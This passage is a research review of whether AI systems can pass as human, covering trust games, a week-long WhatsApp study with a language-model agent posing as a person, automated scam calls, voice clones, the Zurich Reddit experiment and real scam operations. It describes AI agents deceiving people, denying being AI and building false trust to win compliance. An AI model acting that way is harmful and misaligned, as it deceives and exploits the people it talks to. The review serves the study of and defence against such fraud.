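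Exclusion from agreements accounted for only 29 per cent of the payoff gap. The rest came from smaller payoffs in the agreements that players shown as AI did join. Even when all three players agreed, those shown as AI got about 12 pence less. A regulator who checked only whether AI agents could join deals would therefore miss most of the disadvantage. The gap was nearly twice as large in groups with two players shown as human (22 pence) as in groups with one (12 pence).

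Telling people that the AI represented a human made little difference. The gap was 16.0 pence for supposedly independent agents and 14.8 pence for supposed delegates, though the data don't rule out a modest effect. As in Dvorak and colleagues' games, people who use an AI to act for them may pay a penalty even when everyone knows that a human gets the money.

This is strong evidence that the label itself matters, because Godazgar and colleagues assigned labels without regard to how people played. Ten rounds of ordinary human play did not noticeably reduce the gap. The result applies to people who noticed the labels, since the researchers excluded anyone who could not identify them afterwards. Among those who remained, 9.2 per cent said they had doubted that the "AI" players were really AI, which may have slightly reduced the measured gap.

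The penalty may differ from 18 per cent in other settings. Godazgar and colleagues cite studies in which it shrank or disappeared when AI agents acted fairly or when the group shared cooperative norms. Their own game gave players little chance to show fairness except through their offers.

### Bots that drew more cooperation until people knew

In a bargaining game, one player's larger share usually leaves less for the others. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect, but in each round a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does.

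In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of this game with either a person or a bot. They told about half the players the truth about whether their partner was human and lied to the rest. The bot was a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished prolonged defection.

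People cooperated more with a bot they took for human than with a real person. Cooperation between people declined during the game, while cooperation with the bot held steady. When people knew their partner was a bot, they cooperated about ten percentage points less, which eliminated the bot's advantage. By the end, people cooperated with disclosed bots as much as with each other, but only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

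In the first round, people did not treat supposed bots significantly worse than supposed humans. The difference became clear in the second and third rounds, whatever the partner had done before. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 players that people did better if they treated the bot as human. This advice made essentially no difference, so a disclosed bot could not regain cooperation just by explaining that cooperating was in people's interest.

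### Choosing like a person and passing as one

People in that experiment took the bot for a human because the researchers had told them it was one. The bot did not have to hold a conversation, and it sustained cooperation better than people did. A machine can therefore pass as a person without making the choices people typically make.

A behavioural Turing test asks whether a machine's choices in a game look like a person's. Dvorak and colleagues ran one with 647 people, who saw pairs of decisions, one made by a human and one by ChatGPT, and earned a bonus for picking out ChatGPT's. In four of the five games they did no better than chance, and in one of those four, where players tried to name the same planet as their partner, they did worse.

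The exception was a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which raters were right 56 per cent of the time. ChatGPT always cooperated, whereas people facing another human cooperated 56 per cent of the time. A rater who knew this could identify the human whenever the human had defected, and would have to guess only when both had cooperated. With typical human choices, that rater would be right about 72 per cent of the time, but the actual raters had no way to know that ChatGPT always cooperated.

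ChatGPT's choices could pass as human, but raters identified it more easily when they also saw a short written reason for each choice. They then did better than chance in every game except the planet game. ChatGPT tended to explain its choices in technical terms, such as expected payoffs, while people used simpler language.

The opposite happened in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, where players made human choices but most opponents still accepted that they were AI. A behavioural test can therefore help predict how a machine will treat its partners, but not whether those partners will take it for a person.

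### The incentive to stay silent

If people offer less to AI, anyone who uses it to negotiate, trade or answer messages has a reason to hide it, and saying nothing may be enough. In one version of Dvorak and colleagues' games, participants did not know whether their partner had handed the decision to ChatGPT. They expected others to delegate, yet treated the unknown partner much as they treated a human. People also delegated slightly more often when nobody would find out (41 per cent of the time) than when their partner would know (38 per cent).

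This suggests that saying nothing about AI use can be worth as much as claiming to be human. Silence may become less valuable as AI use spreads, if people start to assume that anyone who does not say otherwise is using it. People who write their own messages would then share the penalty and have a reason to prove they are human.

Concealment can benefit the person deceived. Suppose a sender in the trust game would give 40 of her 100 points to a known AI and 60 to a partner she believes is human. Her partner is a machine that always returns half of what it receives. If it discloses that it is a machine, she finishes with 120 points and it keeps 60. If it passes as human, she finishes with 130 and it keeps 90, so both gain from her mistake. But if the machine returns nothing, she finishes with 60 points when she knows what it is and 40 when she thinks it is human.

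Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, with bots as well as with people, which is consistent with both sides gaining. An operator who hides that a player is a bot but shares the gains fairly has deceived people without betraying them. In Godazgar and colleagues' game, by contrast, most of what a machine would gain by hiding its label would come from the other players' shares.

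Even where both sides gain, consent is a problem, because a machine cannot ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might agree to a general policy in advance, as orchestras do when they audition musicians behind a screen. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because hiding a musician's identity makes hiring fairer, while hiding a machine's identity may conflict with respect for the people it deals with.

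A general permission for machines to pass as human would also cover machines that return nothing, and the sender cannot tell which kind she has met until she has sent the money. Such a permission therefore makes sense only where something else limits the harm, such as a cap on payments or an enforceable contract. A disclosure rule would protect senders but reduce cooperation somewhat, and the studies of fair AI agents suggest that the lost cooperation may be recoverable without deception.

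### A few pounds from a stranger

The sums in these experiments were small. The largest possible bonus in Godazgar and colleagues' game was £3.06, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser's decision makers could lose only $2 of money the experimenters had given them. For these players, the added pain of betrayal was greater than the pain of losing the money. If someone risked $2,000 of their own savings, the financial loss might matter far more than the betrayal, though betrayal by a close friend might still hurt more than losing the money. The 18 per cent penalty may also change when people can spend longer thinking about an offer.

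A researcher told the participants what their partner was, and most of them believed it. A covert machine has to convince people on its own that it is human, and keep them convinced while it asks for money. The games also did not show what happens when someone discovers halfway through that a supposed human is a machine. If people then stop cooperating entirely or demand their money back, whoever hid the machine could end up worse off than if they had labelled it honestly.

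In most of these games, players could not identify their partners or meet them again. These conditions are close to those of a fraud in which the fraudster plans to disappear after a single payment. They differ from those of friendship, in which people can learn about each other's past and have a future together to protect.

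## Experiments on people who were not warned

Few researchers have tested whether a machine can pass as human with people who were not warned, because the experiment requires deceiving the participants.

### A week with two partners

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the case of the gardening friend. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a human recruited from the lead author's university. The other was a language-model agent posing as a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi. The rules allowed only text, so nobody could ask for a video call.

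Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on the methods of romance-baiting gangs, whose workers the team had interviewed. These gangs befriend people online and later steer them into fake investments. In the experiment, the conversations stayed platonic and neither partner asked for money. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. Before they learned about the machine, they rated both partners on five-point scales. The machine scored higher on every scale:

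| What the scale measured | Typical statement, paraphrased | p-value of the machine's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | I could confide in this partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Our chats made me feel less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliability | This partner would keep promises | 0.076 |
| Trust online | I was comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall average | | 0.007 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. The machine's lead was therefore clearest on warmth and less certain on reliability, which is hard to judge from a week of friendly messages.

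When asked, 46 per cent of volunteers (about ten people) installed the machine's app and 18 per cent (about four) installed the human's. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the machine. One called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive".

### Doubts that an excuse removed

Some volunteers briefly doubted that the machine was human, usually because it knew so much. One asked whether the supposed engineer was using AI to answer. The machine replied that it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. Gressel and colleagues report that nearly everyone who had doubts eventually decided that the partner was human.

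The machine made some mistakes that a judge in a Turing test would have seized on. It forgot a volunteer's name, and it introduced itself again in the middle of a friendship. An apology for being forgetful was enough to excuse these lapses.

These excuses should have done little to change the volunteers' minds, because a forgetful person was about as likely to offer them as a faulty machine. A denial of being AI was also weak evidence, since the same team found in a separate test that models instructed to pose as human deny being AI. But the volunteers already believed they had a human friend and needed only a reason he might have sent the odd message. Under the text-only rule, they also had nobody to ask except the partner they were doubting.

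### Better than a human, or better than these humans?

The experiment gives good evidence that a machine can keep up a human identity for a week with unwarned people, but weaker evidence that it did this better than a human would. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. Real swindlers may have months of practice, and Gressel and colleagues accept that their staff probably did worse than real swindlers would. The machine also restarted lapsed conversations, which may explain some of its lead, and a more motivated human could have done the same.

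The two partners also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the machine recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. Some volunteers may have wanted the productivity app more, or installed it as a favour to a friend who had worked on it. Swapping the apps for half of the volunteers would have dealt with this.

The small sample weakens the compliance result most. Gressel and colleagues call the gap significant but give no p-value. If ten people complied with the machine and four with the human, the standard test for paired answers gives a p-value below 0.05 only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the machine. Otherwise, the p-value is between about 0.07 and 0.18. The evidence for a difference in overall trust is stronger.

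Ten people withdrew, and Gressel and colleagues attribute this to lack of time or interest. But people may lose interest because they find the machine dull or odd, so the 22 who stayed may have liked it more than most people would. If all ten would have refused both requests, compliance falls to 31 per cent for the machine and 13 per cent for the human.

Other features of the experiment probably raised trust in both partners. They introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the university was in effect vouching for them, and an app that one of them recommended could easily seem safe or part of the study. The rules also required daily contact, whereas most people can ignore a stranger's first message. These features cast more doubt on the 46 per cent than on the gap between the partners. Since installing a free app cost the volunteers almost nothing, we can't use either figure to predict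 how many people would send a new friend $2,000.

### Hindsight, or a question nobody had asked?

After the trust questionnaire, the researchers told the volunteers that one of their partners had been an AI and asked which one. Of the 22 volunteers, 20 chose correctly, whereas guessing would have produced about 11. For a choice between two partners, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9. Jones and Bergen's judges, who were on their guard throughout, did worse than chance against GPT-4.5. The two studies used different models and conversation lengths, but it is still surprising that people who had accepted a machine as a friend could pick it out so well.

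Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious after learning that it happened. They suggest that the volunteers looked back at oddities they had overlooked or excused and saw them as clear signs of a machine. Fraud victims often recognise warning signs in the same way, after the deception has come out.

Hindsight bias can explain the volunteers' confidence but not easily their accuracy. They knew that one partner was a machine but not yet which one. If both had seemed equally human, volunteers looking for oddities would have found some in each, and about half would have accused the human. The partners must therefore have differed in some way the volunteers could detect.

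Alternatively, the clues may have been usable all week, but nobody had asked the question. This explanation fits Levine's truth-default theory and resembles the case of the hidden traitor in the group task that ten Brinke and colleagues describe. If it is right, the volunteers had good sensitivity but were not using it.

But the way the researchers asked made the question easier. The volunteers only had to compare two partners, as in a three-party Turing test, and the message described the AI as "designed to build trust". A volunteer could therefore name whichever partner had tried harder to win them over, without having noticed anything machine-like. Since most people trusted the machine more, this strategy alone would have produced many correct answers.

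Another experiment suggests that asking people whether a machine was present is not always enough for them to recognise it. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) told 20 people to expect a human impostor, then had them chat with a friend and with a machine imitating that friend. After the chats, but before revealing the truth, the researchers asked whether any player might have been an AI. Only six said they had suspected it. These chats lasted ten minutes rather than a week, so participants had less to look back on, but the contrast still suggests that much of the success in the WhatsApp experiment came from telling people that a machine was there.

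People can also register a difference between real and synthetic speech without using it to tell them apart. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that sounded synthetic. Although the listeners knew to listen for synthetic speech, they did worse than chance when the recording was fully synthetic. Their ratings of qualities such as expressiveness and clarity still differed between real and synthetic recordings.

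A larger version of the WhatsApp experiment could test whether volunteers could have used the clues during the week or recognised them only in hindsight. Researchers would ask some volunteers partway through the week how likely each partner was to be an AI, without saying that either was. Others would answer only after a neutral statement that one partner had been an AI, with no mention of building trust. A control group would have two human partners, to show how often people accuse a human. If the clues were usable all along, volunteers asked during the week would already rate the machine as clearly more likely to be an AI than the human. If the suspicion came from hindsight, only volunteers who had been told about the AI would rate it that way. Volunteers who had given a rating during the week could also try to recall it afterwards, and hindsight bias would make them remember more suspicion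 than they had reported.

If people can use the clues, prompting them at the right moment to ask "could this be a machine?" might be enough to protect them. A prompt will help much less if they need to know for certain that a machine is present, because nobody outside a laboratory can give them that certainty.

### Phone calls from a machine

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested automated "vishing", or fraud by voice call, on 240 people. Each person played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls, without knowing that the callers were machines. Two of the calls were requests for public information, and the third was an attempt to get a fictitious secret, such as a password or the chief executive's direct number.

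Overall, 52 per cent of the secretaries gave the secret away, but the rate depended heavily on what they knew about phone fraud. Among those told only to play the part professionally, 46 of 60 (77 per cent) gave it away, compared with 20 of 60 (33 per cent) among those who had learned that phone fraudsters had already targeted the company.

These warnings were about fraud and did not mention machines, so people can resist an automated scam call without realising that it is automated. Of the 116 who kept the secret, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email. These responses are close to an outside check and work equally well against a human caller.

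Longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed, perhaps because they gave people more time to notice a problem, or because people who were already reluctant made the calls longer. The success rates don't show whether the warnings improved judgement or just made people refuse more often. Answering that would require data on how often the warned secretaries turned away honest callers.

After learning that the callers were automated, 68 per cent of participants said that the conversations had seemed realistic. But Figueiredo and colleagues used no human callers for comparison. The participants were also playing someone whose job is to be helpful, and the secrets they were protecting belonged to a fictional company. They might guard their own bank details more carefully.

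A caller posing as a relative has to imitate one particular voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, but correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. Clones were thus more convincing about the speaker's identity than about being human, and identity is usually what people try to work out when they answer the phone.

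Other tests of whether listeners can spot fake speech give similar figures. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites an experiment by Mai and colleagues in which 529 listeners classified real and fake speech correctly 73 per cent of the time. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), a large share of studies find accuracy between 60 and 80 per cent. Listeners in such tests know that some voices may be fake, so their results probably overstate how well an unwarned target would do.

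Knowing the speaker may help people detect a fake voice. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), 102 people listened for fakes of a professor's voice and caught 37 per cent of them. The rate was 27 per cent in the largest group, about two-thirds of whom did not know his voice, and 63 per cent in the best group. The researchers suggest that students who knew the professor very well had an advantage, but that they were also more motivated and worked in computing. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* similarly suggests that people may be harder to fool with clones of their partners and friends, whose voices they remember in detail.

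A familiar voice can draw attention to a clone's flaws. In the experiment in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people often recognised a familiar voice behind an artificial character and then compared the character with the real speaker. But they were looking at a character on a screen, and a parent who hears what sounds like their frightened child on a bad phone line may not stop to compare.

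Software that recognises voices is not a dependable outside check either. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), 9 of 14 participants logged into their own accounts on the messaging service WeChat with a synthetic copy of their voice.

### Passing as someone in particular

The agent in the WhatsApp experiment could pass as any human, and its designers could choose a character that suited it. A machine that imitates a victim's brother has to match a real person the victim knows. This is harder, but the reward is greater because the victim already trusts the brother, so the machine doesn't need months to build that trust.

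*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder it can be to imitate a person convincingly to friends than to strangers. The researchers trained models on ten years of one volunteer's messages, then asked people to rank the models' answers and the volunteer's real answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile, ranked one model's answers above the real ones. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years most often ranked the real answers first, ahead of the best imitation by a significant margin. The result is tentative because the study had only one volunteer and 12 judges. The judges also saw only single answers and could not ask questions.

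Friends and relatives were not very good at detecting an imitation through conversation. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a machine imitating that person. The best machine passed as human in 44 per cent of its conversations. The real people passed in 71 per cent of theirs, so participants mistook a real friend or relative for a machine in nearly three in ten of those chats. These rates give a d′ of about 0.7, even though the participants knew what the study was about and learned the right answer after every chat.

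How often people texted each other predicted their accuracy better than how close they were. Friends and siblings also struggled if they seldom texted each other. A mother who speaks to her son every Sunday may know his voice well but have little idea how he writes. Questions about current events or the person's surroundings reliably exposed the machines, but asking "are you AI?" did not. Questions about current events may no longer work, because those models had no access to recent news and many systems can now search the web.

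People are not very good at recognising friends by text, even when no machine is involved. Wellyanto and colleagues first ran their game among groups of three people who knew each other well. One friend wrote naturally, another imitated that friend, and the third had ten minutes to tell which was which and earned $5 for a correct answer. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. Closeness seems to help the impostor as well as the judge, since the closest-knit group got every round wrong while the next two closest got every round right.

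Their machine then imitated one of the researchers, with 20 of his friends as judges. The friends chose the machine over a human impostor in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the researcher in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The researcher also had to keep up two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

The machine's main fault was exaggeration. Friends noticed too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One insulted the supposed friend and found it suspicious that he did not push back. Another recognised the real researcher when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The rules banned personal questions unrelated to the topic, so the judges could not ask about such memories, as a suspicious relative could.

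These imitations used models that are now old, and some were very small, so newer ones may do better. But people can sometimes check who sent a message even if they can't spot an imitation. A woman who gets a strange message from her brother can call him on the number she already has. She can't do this with a friend she has met only online, because he gave her all the contact details she has for him.

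### AI comments on Reddit

All of these people knew they were taking part in research, even if they did not know what it was about. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who did not know they were being studied. The team posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The author of a post awards a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind.

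According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), its accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The team analysed 478 of these, after dropping posts that later disappeared. Comments based only on the post won a delta 17 per cent of the time, and comments that also used the poster's likely age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics won one 18 per cent of the time. Comments from a model trained to match the forum's style did worse, at 9 per cent, but still better than comments by ordinary users, at 3 per cent.

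The team reports that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments. This suggests that the accounts blended in, but some readers may have been suspicious without saying so, and most had no reason to wonder whether the writer was human. It is also much easier to pass as human in a single comment than in a week of conversation.

Some of the Reddit accounts claimed personal experience. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the invented identities. A survivor's story carries weight because the writer has lived through it, so the comments may have persuaded people partly because they passed as human. The experiment cannot show how much this mattered, because no group of readers knew that the comments came from an AI.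 The comparison with ordinary users is also loose, because researchers assigned posts at random to the three kinds of AI comment, while people chose where to comment and how much effort to make.

### May researchers deceive people without asking?

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. Retraction Watch reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified it, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that a person had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal.

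Critics disputed that the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to the harm to the forum, whose members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that Reddit was making formal legal demands of the researchers. The team eventually decided not to publish, according to The Decoder. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, call the affair a landmark for research ethics.

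Checking each comment for harmful content does not answer Gilbert's objection. Even a polite and accurate comment damages the forum if its author is an invented abuse survivor, because readers will have reason to doubt the next real survivor who posts. The researchers also used these stories to gain readers' trust and then used that trust to collect data, which comes close to betrayal even though nobody lost money.

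The other experiments show that researchers can hide a machine and still ask people for something:

| Experiment | Did people agree to take part in a study? | Did they know a machine might be there? | Who told them the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Yes | No | The researchers |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Yes, and to possible deception | No | The researchers |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Yes | No | The researchers |
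| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The researchers, after each chat |
| The Zurich team | No | No | The moderators |

Gressel and colleagues also watched for signs of distress, reviewed the chats twice a day and let volunteers delete their data afterwards. These safeguards did not prevent all harm. After learning the truth, one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

Asking for consent makes an experiment less realistic. People who have signed up for a study may be more alert than usual, or more trusting because a university is behind it. Figueiredo and colleagues recruited only people who had told the recruitment site that they were willing to take part in studies involving deception. A longer gap between consent and deception could make the situation more natural. For example, people might agree to be tested without warning some time in the next year, and then forget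 they had agreed.

Drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, a reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article proposed a version of this for online communities. Researchers could ask members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research in general, without saying when or where these would appear. The commenter expected most members of the forum to refuse, but that would be a poor reason for the Zurich team not to ask. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand.

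Experiments should not make people lose their savings, even if they agree in advance. Researchers could let participants risk money that the study has given them, or promise to return whatever they lose. Evidence about people losing their own savings to a friend who does not exist has to come from real frauds.

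## What fraud and impersonation cases show

Victims of real fraud can lose their own money and usually have no warning, but researchers don't select them or keep a full record of what happened. The evidence comes from people who worked for scam operations, a company whose software those workers used, the police, and victims who complained.

### Inside the scam compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them victims of human trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

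The insiders described a scam in three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers, for example with a text that seems meant for someone else. They then spend weeks or months building trust with the people who reply. Once a target trusts them, they hand the conversation to senior staff, who introduce a fake investment platform, let the target withdraw small early winnings and then press for much larger sums.

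In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the first two stages. Gressel and colleagues think language models could readily take over this work because it is repetitive, scripted and done by text. The figure describes how one division used its staff, so it doesn't show that a machine could replace 87 per cent of them.

Workers also drop targets who seem poor, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. A model that took over their work would therefore only need to convince the trusting minority who remain.

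All 34 people interviewed from late 2024, when the researchers began asking about AI in more detail, reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in rough drafts for it to rewrite in a particular style, such as that of an "upper-class professional". They also used it to translate messages and to draft replies based on the chat so far. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine. Some operations were testing a system in which one worker used an AI model to answer several targets at once.

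The researchers found the interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample can't show how common AI is across the more than 500 suspected compounds. Still, AI can hardly have been rare if all 34 interviewees used it every day.

In the seven-day experiment, a model persuaded some volunteers to install an app, but nobody reported a syndicate using one for the whole trust-building stage, let alone an entire scam. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than the models, and that senior humans always took over for the final stage, when the scammer asks for money, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

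### Scam networks that used ChatGPT

OpenAI can see what scammers type into its products, so it can study their work without relying on anyone's memory. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an operation it calls "Date Bait". The scammers, who were very likely in Cambodia, targeted young Indonesian men with social media advertisements for a dating and escort service. The advertisements linked to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships and then sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

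On Telegram, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both messaged the target. They later passed him to a "mentor", who set him "missions" that each required a larger payment. The scammers called the last payment the "kill", and blocked him once he had paid as much as he could.

The work was divided in much the same way as in the compounds:

| Stage | Compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied | Date Bait |
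|---|---|---|
| First contact | Workers with scripts, and some AI-written greetings | AI-written advertisements and a chatbot |
| Building trust | Workers who used ChatGPT to translate and draft | Workers with ChatGPT, plus automated software |
| Taking the money | Senior staff | A "mentor" who used ChatGPT to write and translate |

Of these cases, the receptionist comes closest to a machine passing as human on its own, but its task was easy because it only had to flirt and offer a menu. A man who had clicked on an advertisement for escorts may also not have cared whether the receptionist was real. OpenAI thinks the ad targeting did much to attract victims, and that AI-written content was not decisive by itself in the operations it studied.

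In July 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* described another network, probably based in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and also posed as law enforcement agencies to demand fines. Its members used ChatGPT to create personas, write and translate messages, and forge documents such as passports and legal notices. They also used it to record workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts.

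The size of both operations is uncertain. The scammers' own messages suggest that each dealt with hundreds of targets and that Date Bait took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify the losses, and scammers may exaggerate to impress their bosses. OpenAI also sees only part of the activity of any group that uses other companies' models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the groups the company banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, not building new ones around it. Their success is therefore hard to interpret as evidence about the machine alone. Suppose a worker who speaks no Spanish uses ChatGPT to court a woman in Madrid. The model's fluent Spanish reassures her if she suspects a foreigner, and the worker can send a voice message or appear on video if she suspects a bot. Together they can fool her even if neither could alone.

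Scammers also try to keep their targets from checking what they are told. The Poipet network told some targets to keep their conversations secret. Another network in OpenAI's February report posed as law firms that could recover money for fraud victims. It produced fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help. OpenAI also linked it to a website that imitated the FBI's complaint centre, so victims who sought help there would have been contacting the fraudsters.

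### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, fraudsters used a fake video meeting to steal HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) from the engineering firm Arup. The Hong Kong police believe the fraudsters recorded the meeting in advance, although people often cite the case as a live impersonation.

The fraud against Arup began with a message to an employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office. The message seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024. The University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) reports that the employee suspected a phishing email but joined the meeting.

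In the meeting, the employee saw several people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that every participant except him was fake, and that the fraudsters had based the fakes on video and audio from YouTube. He introduced himself briefly and had no other chance to speak. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the supposed executives acted too busy to be interrupted. The "chief financial officer" gave his instructions and abruptly ended the meeting.

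By then the employee had dropped his doubts. The fraudsters sent further instructions by instant message, and he made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts within a week. He discovered the fraud about a week later, when he contacted head office.

His first suspicion was correct, and he looked at more evidence before he paid, but that evidence came from the people he suspected. A video call is an outside check only if the target places it, using contact details from before the suspicious message. If he had called the chief financial officer or head office this way before the first transfer, he would almost certainly have stopped the fraud. The average transfer was about $1.7 million, so a $5 call that would reliably expose a fraud was worth making if the chance of fraud was above one in 340,000.

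The employee may have weighed the risks differently from Arup, because the company stood to lose the money but he would have had to question a senior executive's orders. A rule that staff must call back before any large transfer lets them check an order without accusing anyone of lying.

The Hong Kong police also advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, or to test the caller with questions. Either check would probably have exposed a recording, but both are less dependable against a live face swap, especially when a human fraudster is using it and can answer the questions. Calling a known number works against both recordings and live face swaps.

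The fake colleagues never had to answer a question, so the case doesn't show whether a machine can pass as human in conversation. The fraudsters succeeded by copying familiar faces and voices and by arranging a meeting in which nobody could test them. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called it "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said that the fraudsters had not compromised any of the firm's systems. He later spent about 45 minutes making a live deepfake of himself with free software, and the result was not very convincing.

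The trick may have worked again in May 2024. According to the Hong Kong government, an employee of another multinational spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer, who told them to transfer almost HK$4 million. The police think these fraudsters also played altered recordings.

### Counting the losses

Estimates of such fraud vary widely. The Hong Kong legislator had asked about a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in early 2024. The government answered that the police, who had kept separate figures since 2023, knew of three cases.

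The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives much larger figures for the United States, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints related to AI, with reported losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if the person who files it mentions AI, and many victims don't realise AI played a part. If a machine posed as a lover for three months and the victim never found out, the complaint would describe an ordinary romance scam. The FBI's figures are therefore likely to miss the cases in which a machine passed as human most successfully.

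The $893 million may also include cases in which no machine posed as anyone. A victim might mention AI because the fraudster promised profits from an "AI trading" program, or might mistake a fluent human fraudster for a chatbot. The losses caused by machines that pass as human could therefore be higher or lower than this figure.

AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average of $20,699 for all complaints. This difference doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can take, because PPC Land reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, and investment complaints of all kinds average about $118,500. People aged 60 and over don't seem to bear an unusual share of the AI-related losses. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts their losses at $352 million, or 39 per cent of the AI-related total, compared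 with their 37 per cent share of all reported losses.

The missing count of failed attempts is a bigger problem. A thousand successful frauds could result from 10,000 approaches by machines or from 10 million, and the complaints would look much the same. Without the number of approaches, nobody can calculate how often a machine passed as human or how often it got paid. Automatic filters are unlikely to supply that number. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them because friendly messages look harmless.

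The FBI's Operation Level Up gives a clearer view of how people behave when their savings are at risk. Its agents look for people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and warn them. Of the 3,780 victims they notified in 2025, 78 per cent had not known they were being scammed. One victim was about to sell her house to invest $500,000, and another was about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement savings.

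Large stakes had evidently not made these people suspicious. The 78 per cent figure probably overstates how often victims remain unaware, since people who had already become suspicious and left would have been harder to find. The FBI also does not report how many of the scams used AI. But the unaware victims had no reason to test whether their partner was a machine, because they had not yet begun to doubt the investment.

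### When the scammers are the ones fooled

Scammers are a very different audience for a machine because they practise deception for a living, know that others may be deceiving them, and lose working time if they pursue a target who does not exist. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) studied them using Chatterbox, a system in which language models pose as victims.

The researchers created profiles for 37 fictional people on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky and waited for scammers to write. Each character had a family, a job, hobbies and a set of computer-generated selfies. The system delayed its replies and kept track of the character's local time, since earlier versions had said "good morning" in the evening. If a scammer suggested an app the model could not use, the model made an excuse, such as a forgotten password.

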